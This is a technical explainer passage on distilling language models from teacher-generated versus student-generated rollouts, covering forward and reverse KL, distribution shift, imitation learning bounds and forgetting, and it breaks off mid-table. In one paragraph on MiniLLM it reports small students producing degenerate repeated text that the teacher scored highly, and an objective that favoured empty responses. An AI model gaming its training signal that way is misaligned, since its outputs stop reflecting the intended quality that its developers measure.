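# Student-generated and teacher-generated rollouts in language model distillation: distribution shift, coverage and forgetting

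## What are student-generated and teacher-generated rollouts?

Distillation trains one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and more capable, and the student takes less compute to run. For language models, the training data consists of rollouts. A rollout is a complete response to a training prompt, sampled from a model one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point in the rollout, training compares the student's prediction of the next token with the teacher's and adjusts the student to bring the two closer.

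Distillation is called off-policy if the teacher writes the rollouts, and on-policy if the student writes them in its current state of training. "Policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the rule an agent uses to pick its next action; a language model's actions are tokens. Off-policy distillation is the older practice, and it is simpler because one stored set of teacher responses can be used for a whole training run and for any number of later students. On-policy distillation needs new text from the student throughout training. Researchers have credited it with better generalization and less forgetting of earlier abilities, but Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that much of the evidence comes from comparisons that changed several parts of the training recipe at once.

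### How a language model writes

A language model takes in a text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Vocabularies are large: the one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a recent model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has about 128,000 entries. The model first computes a score $z_v$, called a logit, for each token $v$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

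$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\gamma}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\gamma}}$$

The number $\gamma$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top few tokens, and a high one spreads it out. A sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end.

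A prefix is the prompt plus the response tokens so far, which together form the model's input when it predicts the next token. A response of 500 tokens contains 500 prefixes, and distillation can use each one as a separate training example.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6. The teacher typically writes "60 + 42 = 102", while the student, which is weaker at arithmetic, writes "60 + 48 = 108". The two rollouts are the same up to the plus sign. After that, the student continues from prefixes that the teacher almost never produces, so training on the teacher's text would not have covered them. This difference between the prefixes a student trains on and those it encounters when it writes by itself is called distribution shift.

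### The general loss

A single formula covers both kinds of distillation. Piskorz and colleagues give a version of it, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\rho}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(\pi_S^{\theta}(\cdot\mid s_n),\;\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_n)\big)\right]$$

We take a prompt $x$ from the training set and sample a response $y$ from some rollout policy $\rho$. At each of the $N$ positions in the response, we measure the divergence $D$ between the student's next-token probabilities $\pi_S^{\theta}$ and the teacher's $\pi_T$, given the same prefix $s_n$. We then average over positions, responses and prompts. Here $\theta$ is the student's weights, which training adjusts.

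Setting $\rho$ to the teacher gives off-policy distillation, and setting it to the student gives on-policy distillation. The rest of the formula can stay the same, so an experimenter can change only the source of the text. Developers do average the loss in different ways. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, gives a loss that pools all the trainable tokens in a batch, so a long response counts more than a short one.

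Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the most common way of training a model on examples, is a special case. The text $y$ is fixed in advance, and the teacher's probabilities are replaced by a "one-hot" target, which puts probability 1 on the token that comes next and 0 on all others. The loss at each position then reduces to $-\log \pi_S(y_n)$, the negative log of the probability the student gives the next token. Either people or a teacher model may have written the text. If a teacher model wrote it, SFT is a rough form of off-policy distillation, since each token is one sample from the teacher's probabilities.

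### One training step of each kind

In off-policy distillation, the teacher answers all the prompts before training begins, and the developer stores the answers. Each training step runs the student once over a batch of these responses. For each prefix, the student outputs its probabilities for the next token, without generating any text of its own. The teacher's probabilities at the same prefixes come from a similar pass, which the developer can also run once and store. The training step then computes the divergence between the two sets of probabilities and uses its gradient to update the student's weights so that the loss falls. The teacher's weights stay frozen, and the stored text stays the same however much the student changes.

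In an on-policy step, the current student writes a response to each prompt. The teacher then computes its own next-token probabilities at every prefix of that response, including those that follow a mistake. Training updates the student using the divergence between the two models' predictions, and the updated student writes the next responses. Writing is slow because the model produces tokens one at a time, whereas scoring finished text takes a single pass. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) notes that having the smaller model write the responses saves compute, and that training can use partial rollouts because a token's score does not depend on how the response ends.

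The student's weights affect the loss in an on-policy step in two ways. They set the student's probabilities at each prefix, which are compared with the teacher's, and they influence which prefixes are sampled. Most methods compute the gradient only through the first effect and treat the sampled response as fixed data. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) take this approach in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* and argue that it keeps training stable and limits the computation required. However, the update improves the student's choice at a given prefix without accounting for how that choice affects later prefixes.

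Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, reserve "on-policy" for text generated by the current student, though in practice the term is often used more loosely. Under this definition, responses saved from the same student a thousand updates ago are off-policy. Running the teacher over them again updates the scores, but the prefixes still come from the older student.

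### Forward and reverse KL

The divergence $D$ is nearly always a form of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It has two directions:

$$\text{forward KL}=\sum_{v}\pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)},\qquad \text{reverse KL}=\sum_{v}\pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Forward KL is an average weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL is weighted by the student's. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C. The teacher splits most of its probability about evenly between A and B, while the student puts most of its probability on A.

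| Token | Teacher | Student | Contribution to forward KL | Contribution to reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.98 | −0.34 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.91 | −0.04 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.57 | 0.62 |

The totals are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Nearly all of the forward KL comes from token B, which has high probability under the teacher and almost none under the student. Reverse KL weights B by only 0.01, so B contributes little, leaving a moderate penalty for the student putting too much probability on A. If we exchange the two columns, so that the teacher is nearly certain of A while the student splits its probability between A and B, forward KL becomes 0.62 and reverse KL becomes 1.57. Reverse KL is now larger because the student puts about half its probability on B, which is unlikely under the teacher.

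Researchers therefore call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. The difference matters most when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong et al., 2023) argues that forward KL forces such a student to spread its probability too widely, including over text the teacher is very unlikely to generate, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the teacher's main modes.

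Computing either KL exactly requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. A version that needs less computation uses only the token that appears in the rollout. For forward KL on teacher text, this is ordinary SFT. In the first example, the student's loss is 0.02 if the teacher wrote A and 4.61 if it wrote B or C. Weighted by the teacher's probabilities, these losses average 2.31, which exceeds the forward KL by 0.74, the teacher's entropy (its built-in randomness). Changing the student doesn't affect the teacher's entropy, so on average both losses update the student in the same direction.

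For reverse KL on student text, the one-token version is the log of the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's. In the example, it is 0.67 on 98 draws in 100 and −3.89 when the student picks B, so the estimate is correct on average but varies widely between draws. The DeepSeek team found that it made gradients noisy and training often unstable, so they switched to the full vocabulary. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another large Chinese model, describes a training stage that uses the one-token version.

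Distillation conventionally uses forward KL on teacher text and reverse KL on student text. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) traces this convention to the KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses. The forward KL splits exactly into token-level forward KLs on the teacher's prefixes, and the reverse KL splits exactly into token-level reverse KLs on the student's prefixes. With full-vocabulary probabilities, however, a developer can apply either token-level KL to either kind of text, which gives four combinations. Agarwal and colleagues had already used one of the unconventional combinations in 2023, forward KL on the student's own rollouts. Comparing conventional off-policy with conventional on-policy distillation changes both the text and the loss, so the result can't be attributed to either one alone.

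### Reinforcement learning and self-distillation

On-policy distillation takes its sampling method from reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model also trains on its own responses. In RL, each whole response gets a single reward, such as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Thinking Machines Lab compares RL to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won. It compares off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster, whose games reach positions a beginner seldom sees, and on-policy distillation to playing with an engine that grades each of your moves.

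In one of its examples of such grading, a small student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, a much larger model that answers the question correctly, assigned low probability to the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what the student had already written.

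The teacher can also be the same model as the student. In self-distillation with privileged context, the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees information the student won't have in use, such as a hint, a worked solution or feedback on a failed attempt. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the student is Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, plus a small set of added trainable weights called a LoRA adapter. The student samples a completion from its own prompt. The procedure then switches the adapter off, which restores the original model, and places a separate teacher prompt in front of the same completion. The restored model's next-token probabilities become the target, and the loss is forward KL over the full vocabulary. The teacher starts with no greater skill than the student, so anything the student learns from it comes from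 the added context.

### Measuring what a student gains and loses

The simplest measure of learning is accuracy on the target task, averaged over repeated attempts, but it doesn't show how successes are spread across problems. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half has the same 50 percent average as a model that solves every problem half the time. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, distinguishes these two models. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a problem that the model solves one time in twenty has a pass@64 of about 96 percent. Researchers use pass@k to see which problems a model can solve at all.

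*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, compares two ways of further training an 8-billion-parameter student that had already been through off-policy distillation. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, RL raised the student's average accuracy from 55.0 to 67.6 percent, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent. Pass@64 stayed at 90.0 percent after RL and rose to 93.3 percent after on-policy distillation. The Qwen team took this rise as a sign that the student had widened its range, but the test has 30 problems, so the rise amounts to one more problem. The 2025 edition also shows a gain of one problem, from 83.3 to 86.7 percent.

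Training a model on something new can also damage its existing abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. To detect it, researchers run general benchmarks, unrelated to the new task, before and after training. Acquisition is the accuracy gained on the new task, and retention is the change in the general benchmark scores. Piskorz and colleagues report the drop in the mean score on seven such benchmarks. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on internal company documents and checked only whether it still followed instructions as well as before. A mean over seven benchmarks can hide a collapse on one of them, while a single test misses damage to other abilities.

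Forgetting also happens in ordinary model development. After the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned mathematical reasoning through RL, the Qwen team trained it in two more stages to make it more generally useful. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 83.8 to 81.4, and its score on a programming benchmark fell from 68.4 to 65.7. The team suspected that the broader training had weakened the model's specialized skills, and accepted the tradeoff.

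### From soft targets to current practice

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave distillation its modern form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their small model learned from the correct labels and from "soft targets", the large model's full set of probabilities, softened by a high temperature. A classifier makes one prediction per input, so the choice between student-generated and teacher-generated text arose only with models that generate sequences.

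Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush studied translation models in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). The teacher translates the training sentences, using a search for its most probable output, and the student trains on those translations as if they were the reference. This is the simplest form of off-policy distillation, and it needs only the teacher's text. *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that the method improves English-to-German translation by up to 4 points of BLEU, a standard score of translation quality.

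The idea of letting the learner act and having an expert correct it comes from imitation learning, a field close to robotics. There, the DAgger algorithm collected states that the learner itself had reached and had an expert label them. Two papers brought the idea to the distillation of large language models in June 2023. In one of them, Agarwal and colleagues introduced Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD). At each step of GKD, the student writes the batch with probability $\lambda$; otherwise the batch comes from a fixed dataset. Earlier methods such as ImitKD, from 2020, correspond to $\lambda = 0.5$. Agarwal and colleagues were the first to explore $\lambda = 1$, where the student writes all the text. Their students had already been through SFT, because a teacher can give little useful feedback on incoherent text.

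The other paper, MiniLLM, aimed to minimize the reverse KL between whole responses. Gu and colleagues therefore kept the part of the gradient that GKD drops and, as in RL, credited each token with its effect on everything that followed. This led to problems that also occur in RL. Small students produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly, and the raw objective favored responses so short that some were empty. Gu and colleagues corrected for length and sampled from a mixture of the student's and teacher's probabilities, with a weight of 0.2 on the teacher's. The rollouts in this founding paper of on-policy distillation were therefore partly teacher-generated.

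Large developers have since adopted the method for different purposes. The Qwen team uses it to make small models from large ones. Its small Qwen3 models train first on teacher responses and then on their own responses, with a 32- or 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. In the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model, the on-policy stage took about 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for RL. The team did not include a run that continued training on teacher rollouts. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes similar distillation from the larger Muse Spark model, and reports that on-policy distillation between SFT and RL gave consistently better results after RL than going straight from SFT to RL.

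Other developers use on-policy distillation to combine skills. The DeepSeek-V4 team trained separate specialists with SFT and RL, then distilled more than ten of them into one student, which generated all the rollouts. This replaced the stage in which the previous model was trained on a mixture of RL tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the same idea with two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic work and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The type of task determines which teacher scores a rollout.

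The GLM-5 team uses the method to counter forgetting. Its model goes through several RL stages in a row, and each can make it lose some of what it learned in earlier ones. In a final stage, the model answers prompts from those earlier stages, with versions of the model saved at the end of each stage acting as teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) names Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as other models whose developers report some form of the method, though in less detail.

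## Why can training on the teacher's text leave a student unprepared for its own?

In off-policy distillation, distribution shift matters because one mistake can lead to more. A student that writes "60 + 48" for 17 × 6 gets 108, and any later step that uses 108 will be wrong too. The student's next predictions can also become less accurate because the text is now unlike its training data. This makes further mistakes more likely, and each one takes the text further from anything the teacher would write.

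Researchers on text generation also call distribution shift "exposure bias", because training exposes the model only to text from another source. Papers on distillation often treat the harm from this shift as established. For example, *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (Jang, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a known weakness of training on fixed teacher text, especially in long reasoning. Theorists disagree about when the shift does harm, and their debate starts from results in imitation learning that predate modern language models.

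### The classical bounds

Distillation can be described as imitation learning in which the student is the learner, the teacher is the expert, prefixes are states and next tokens are actions. The simplest imitation learning method, behavior cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each state recorded while the expert was acting. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that ordinary next-token training on fixed text is behavior cloning with a particular loss, so imitation learning theory applies to it.

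Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the standard bound for this method:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, $\pi$ is the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. The bound holds when each step costs between 0 and 1, whether or not the learner can recover from a mistake.

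The $T^2$ comes from multiplying the chance that the learner leaves the expert's path by the number of steps that could follow. On that path the learner's error rate is $\epsilon$, so its chance of leaving within $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. The training error does not measure how the learner behaves after it leaves. In the worst case, it receives the maximum penalty at every remaining step, for up to $T$ steps.

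Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave a different bound for a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ on the states that it visits itself:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$$

The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The proof of the bound uses runs in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the learner and expert disagree at that step, and adds at most $u$. After $T$ such moves, the learner acts at every step.

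If an expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If some mistakes can't be corrected, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than the one for behavior cloning.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to train a learner that has a low error rate on its own states. The learner first trains on a recording of the expert. In each later round, the expert labels the states the learner has reached, and the learner trains again on everything collected so far. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to $T$. On-policy distillation uses the same idea, but it usually trains only on the student's latest responses, and the teacher supplies probabilities instead of a single action. The benefit of both methods depends on whether the learner can reach a low error rate on its own states,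 which the bound doesn't guarantee.

### A hundred tokens at 1 percent error

Suppose the student departs from the teacher on 1 percent of tokens and writes 100 tokens. If it never recovers from a slip, every token after the slip is also wrong. The chance that token $t$ is wrong is then $1-0.99^t$, and the expected number of wrong tokens is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right)\approx 37$$

If the student recovers at the next token, the expected number of wrong tokens is 100 × 0.01 = 1. A student in between might have a one-in-ten chance of recovering at each token. The table gives the expected number for each of these students.

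| Response length | Never recovers | One-in-ten chance per token | Recovers at the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 100 tokens | 37 | 8.4 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 901 | 90 | 10 |

The never-recovers column is a worst case, though such cases do exist. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem, due to Kääriäinen, in which a learner with these numbers would make about 29 mistakes. But much of what a student writes is easier to repair. An odd word seldom ruins the rest of a paragraph, whereas a wrong number in a calculation often ruins the answer. The table also shows that the ability to recover matters little in a ten-token answer but a great deal in a thousand-token one.

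Arora and colleagues tried to measure where real text falls between these extremes. They gave GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter model, the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it write up to 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text served as the expert. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length, as the theory allows. The total error was 61 percent above the level expected with no accumulation when the model always chose its most probable token, and 39 percent above it when the model sampled normally. The worst case would allow an increase of several hundredfold. It is doubtful that the fine-tuned copy judges degenerate text sensibly, and the measurement depends on this.

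The usual tests don't detect this problem. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's accuracy, averages the model's error over prefixes taken from real text, so it reflects how often the model makes mistakes but not what happens after it makes one. The same is true of a distillation loss measured on held-out teacher responses.

### Why logarithmic loss can avoid the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argued that the $T^2$ came largely from the way earlier researchers had analyzed the problem. The classical bound takes the per-step error rate as given and asks how much damage it can do. Foster and colleagues asked how low the error gets when a learner trains on $n$ expert runs with logarithmic loss, the loss used in SFT. For an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, they proved, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

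$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is a reward instead of a cost, so the left side is how far the trained learner $\hat\pi$ falls short of the expert. $R$ is the largest total reward for a run, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could end up with, which measures how much there is to learn. The length $T$ doesn't appear, so if the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, then $R=1$ and a long solution is no harder to imitate than a short one.

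The summed logarithmic loss over a response is the negative log of the probability that the student gives to the whole response, so minimizing it fits the distribution of complete responses. Foster and colleagues then considered the chance that student and teacher disagree anywhere in a response. This chance is the same whichever of them is writing, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. A student that rarely disagrees with the teacher on the teacher's text will therefore rarely disagree with it on its own.

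This doesn't contradict the classical bound, because $\epsilon$ and $T$ are no longer independent. In the example, a 1 percent error rate means the student leaves the teacher's path in 63 percent of its 100-token responses. Under the new conditions, adding teacher responses lowers that share at a speed that doesn't depend on response length. The error rate per token must then be lower for longer responses, which is plausible because each long response contains more training examples.

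The result requires that the student can represent the teacher exactly, that the total reward stays bounded as responses get longer, and that the student uses the same weights at every position, as a transformer does, so that a longer response doesn't mean more to learn. Learning is slower when the teacher samples its tokens, as language models do, because the shortfall then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. It still doesn't depend on length when each response gets a single reward. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, no method of querying the expert on the learner's own states can do better in general. Querying can still help on particular problems, and Foster and colleagues constructed one where the expert's opening move is random and very complicated, but any mistake in it is easy to correct at the next step. A learner working from recordings has to master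 the opening, while DAgger only has to learn the correction.

Foster and colleagues trained imitators with the same architecture as the expert but fresh weights, so that the imitator could in principle match the expert exactly. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they varied the length of runs from 50 to 500 steps and found no penalty for longer ones. In their one language task, a small GPT-2 model had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, and there the imitator's shortfall grew with length. They attribute this to the task itself getting harder, and in support they show that the expert's weights grew larger with length. That explanation is reasonable, but weight size is an indirect measure of difficulty, and the bracket task is the closest of their four to what language models do.

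### When the student cannot match the teacher

The condition most likely to fail in distillation is that the student can represent the teacher, since developers often distill to get a smaller model. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example of this mismatch, called misspecification. They measure the distance between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole responses. In some problems, the closest possible student is a small distance $\epsilon^2$ from the teacher, but next-token training on unlimited teacher text produces a student whose distance is proportional to $\epsilon^2T$, which grows with the response length $T$.

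In their analysis, access to the teacher's probabilities, which distillation normally has, removes some failures, such as those caused by tokens to which the student gives almost no probability, but it doesn't remove the factor $T$. They also don't find that training on student-generated text solves the problem in general. Their lower bound covers every method that adds up losses token by token, including Forward, a predecessor of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each step on the states that the earlier policies reach. However, the mismatch in their proof is exponentially small, and they describe finding a stronger example as an open problem. The bound also concerns matching the teacher's whole distribution, which a student doesn't need to do to solve a problem correctly.

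Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, tested whether the length penalty comes from too few samples or from misspecification, where the learner can't match the expert. The experts controlled a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid, and saw the full physical state. The learners saw only the last three observations, so they couldn't always tell what the expert was reacting to. The team varied the run length from 50 to 450 steps, with five repetitions each, and scaled the results so that any remaining growth would indicate compounding. Behavior cloning depended strongly on length, and DAgger depended on it less. Foster and colleagues had found almost no such dependence in similar tasks when the learner could match the expert, so Song and colleagues concluded that misspecification may be the more fundamental cause.

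The two papers compared here used different setups. Song and colleagues trained with squared error, for instance, although Foster and colleagues had found squared error and logarithmic loss about equally good on the walker. A robot that lacks information is also only roughly comparable to a language model that has too few parameters. Both are unable to do what the expert does in some states, but more parameters would help only the language model.

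A small student's error rate may have a floor. Suppose no amount of teacher text can get it below one departure in 1,000 tokens. About 10 percent of its 100-token responses will then contain a departure, as will 63 percent of its 1,000-token responses and nearly all of its 10,000-token ones. Some departures are harmless, so these are not failure rates. But in long responses the student will almost certainly have to continue from text the teacher wouldn't have written, and how it continues begins to matter more than how rarely it departs. A student about as capable as its teacher can keep lowering its error rate if it is trained on plenty of teacher text, and so can a small student that gives short, simple answers. In those cases, compounding error is a weaker reason to use student rollouts.

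### When the teacher makes random mistakes

On-policy distillation can also beat SFT when student and teacher have the same architecture, for example when the teacher is a copy that has been through RL. Misspecification can't easily explain that. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that it happens because the teacher is an imperfect version of the expert we want to imitate. In their model, the teacher usually follows a clean expert, but at each step it has probability $\eta$ of acting according to a noise distribution instead.

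If noise affects each token independently with probability $\eta$, a recorded response of $T$ tokens is free of noise with probability $(1-\eta)^T$. For $\eta=0.01$, that is 37 percent at 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 at 1,000. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of recordings needed to match the clean expert also grows exponentially with length. If the learner instead writes the text and asks the noisy teacher for its choice at each step, noise affects the teacher's answers but not the text, and the number of queries needed grows at most with the square of the length. The general version of this result assumes that the learner knows how the noise works. Another version drops that assumption but requires a clean expert that has only one possible choice at each step.

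One study tested the idea on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with the teacher corrupted 20 percent of the time, and on grade-school math problems, with the teacher sampling at temperature 4. Its on-policy method did much better than training on recorded teacher text in these conditions, but the two did about equally well with a clean teacher. A temperature of 4 is far above normal use and produces very erratic text, so the experiments support the mechanism but don't show how much it matters for an ordinary teacher.

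### Can the student learn to recover?

The factor $u$ in the DAgger bound depends on whether the expert can recover from a bad situation. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tests this with language-model agents, which act over many turns in an environment. The teacher took over from an untrained student at late points in its attempts, chosen where the two disagreed most. In every environment, the teacher did better from these points than the student had. This suggests that a strong model that is allowed to act can repair many of the student's mistakes. It does not show whether the teacher's scores on such text are equally useful.

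A student also has to learn how to recover from its mistakes. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B in four ways, varying whether the student or the teacher wrote the history of the task so far and whether the student or the teacher wrote the next action. It then restarted all four students from the same 100 histories containing errors on each of three benchmarks, which involved answering questions with tools, doing household tasks in a text-based world and shopping on a simulated website. The student trained on student histories with teacher actions, the combination closest to DAgger, was the best at correcting the error and finishing the task. Students trained on teacher histories did better on fresh tasks than the one trained entirely on its own text, as in purely on-policy distillation, but neither approach had an advantage when starting from a mistake. The purely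 on-policy student had practiced on its own mistakes, but without the teacher demonstrating what to do next.

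## Does a student learn a task better from its own rollouts?

A direct test would train two copies of a student on the same prompts, one on its own rollouts and one on the teacher's, and compare their accuracy. Most published comparisons conventionally pair forward KL with teacher text and reverse KL with student text, so they change the loss as well as the source of the text. This convention comes from a mathematical derivation that also shows why developers can use other pairings.

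### Where the usual pairing comes from

Each model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities, and the logarithm of that probability is a sum. Let $s_n$ be the prefix before token $n$. The forward KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_S(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\left[\sum_{n}\log\frac{\pi_T(y_n\mid s_n)}{\pi_S(y_n\mid s_n)}\right]$$

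Now fix one prefix and average over the next token alone. The teacher writes that token too, so the average is the token-level forward KL at that prefix. Doing this at every position gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)=\sum_{n}\mathbb{E}_{s_n\sim\pi_T}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_n)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid s_n)\big)\Big]$$

The same steps applied to the reverse KL, where the student writes the response, give

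$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)=\sum_{n}\mathbb{E}_{s_n\sim\pi_S}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid s_n)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_n)\big)\Big]$$

In both formulas, the model that writes the response determines which prefixes occur and whose probabilities weight the next token. These two choices can be made separately, because both models can give their full next-token probabilities after any text. At a given prefix, both KLs are zero exactly when the student matches the teacher, so the choice between them matters only when the student doesn't match the teacher yet, or can't.

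The derivation also supports the on-policy pairing less well than the off-policy one. The teacher's text doesn't depend on the student's weights, so token-level forward KL on that text has exactly the same gradient as the whole-response forward KL. Piskorz and colleagues point out that on-policy updates are generally not the gradient of the whole-response reverse KL, because on-policy methods usually ignore how the student's weights affect which prefixes it reaches.

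### How each loss corrects the student

The practical difference between the two losses lies in their gradients with respect to the student's logits. At temperature 1, raising the logit of token $v$ changes the log-probability of any token $u$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log\pi_S(u)}{\partial z_v}=\mathbf{1}[u=v]-\pi_S(v)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[u=v]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Only the term $-\sum_u\pi_T(u)\log\pi_S(u)$ of the forward KL depends on the student. Substituting the rate into it gives

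$$\frac{\partial\,\text{forward KL}}{\partial z_v}=\pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v)$$

In the reverse KL, the student's probability appears both as the weight and inside the logarithm. Differentiating the logarithm contributes nothing in total, because the probabilities always add up to one. The weight contributes

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{reverse KL}}{\partial z_v}=\pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-\text{reverse KL}\right]$$

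The table below gives both gradients for the earlier three-token example. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a token's logit goes up when its gradient is negative.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Forward-KL gradient | Reverse-KL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.051 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.01 | −0.48 | −0.045 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.006 |

Forward KL pushes the missed token B up about ten times as hard as reverse KL does. The gap widens as the student's probability for B shrinks, because that probability multiplies the reverse-KL gradient. If the student gave B only 0.001 and A the rest, the gradients would be −0.49 for forward KL and −0.007 for reverse KL.

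The reverse-KL gradient is instead the larger one when the student gives high probability to a token that has low probability under the teacher. If we swap the two columns of probabilities, the forward-KL gradient on B is 0.48 and the reverse-KL gradient is 1.14. A forward-KL gradient always lies between −1 and 1, but a reverse-KL gradient has no upper limit as the teacher's probability approaches zero. Piskorz and colleagues therefore expected reverse KL to be more sensitive than forward KL to whether the student or the teacher generates the rollouts.

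### Reverse KL as a reward for every token

Zhao and colleagues show that the reverse-KL gradient has the same form as a reinforcement learning update:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{reverse KL}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_S}\big[r(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_S(v)\big],\qquad r(v)=\log\pi_T(v)-\log\pi_S(v)$$

The student draws a token, receives the reward $r(v)$, and becomes more likely to repeat the token if the reward is positive. In the example, B's large reward has little effect because the student draws B only once in a hundred tries. Ordinary RL has the same weakness, since it can't reward an action the model never takes, but here every token gets its own reward.

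Combining the two rollout sources with the two losses gives four familiar kinds of training. Forward KL on teacher text is SFT with softer targets, and on student text it is close to DAgger. Reverse KL on student text is standard on-policy distillation, and on teacher text it resembles offline RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of another agent's behavior.

### All four combinations in one experiment

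Zhao and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student in all four ways, using math problems as prompts and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters as teachers. Every run used the full vocabulary, the same learning rate and 1,000 training steps. Some runs capped responses at 128 tokens and others at 4,096. They tested the students on four sets of math problems, from the grade-school GSM8K to AIME 2024, then trained each student for 1,000 steps of RL with a reward for correct answers.

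The table averages the published results over both teachers and all four tests. Pass@k uses three or five attempts per problem, and the tests cut responses off at 8,192 tokens.

| Training length | Rollouts | Loss | Accuracy (%) | Pass@k (%) | Mean response length | Accuracy after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Teacher | Forward KL | 30.7 | 46.4 | 3,400 | 33.8 |
| 128 | Teacher | Reverse KL | 32.8 | 45.2 | 3,100 | 31.8 |
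| 128 | Student | Forward KL | 29.2 | 46.2 | 4,800 | 32.2 |
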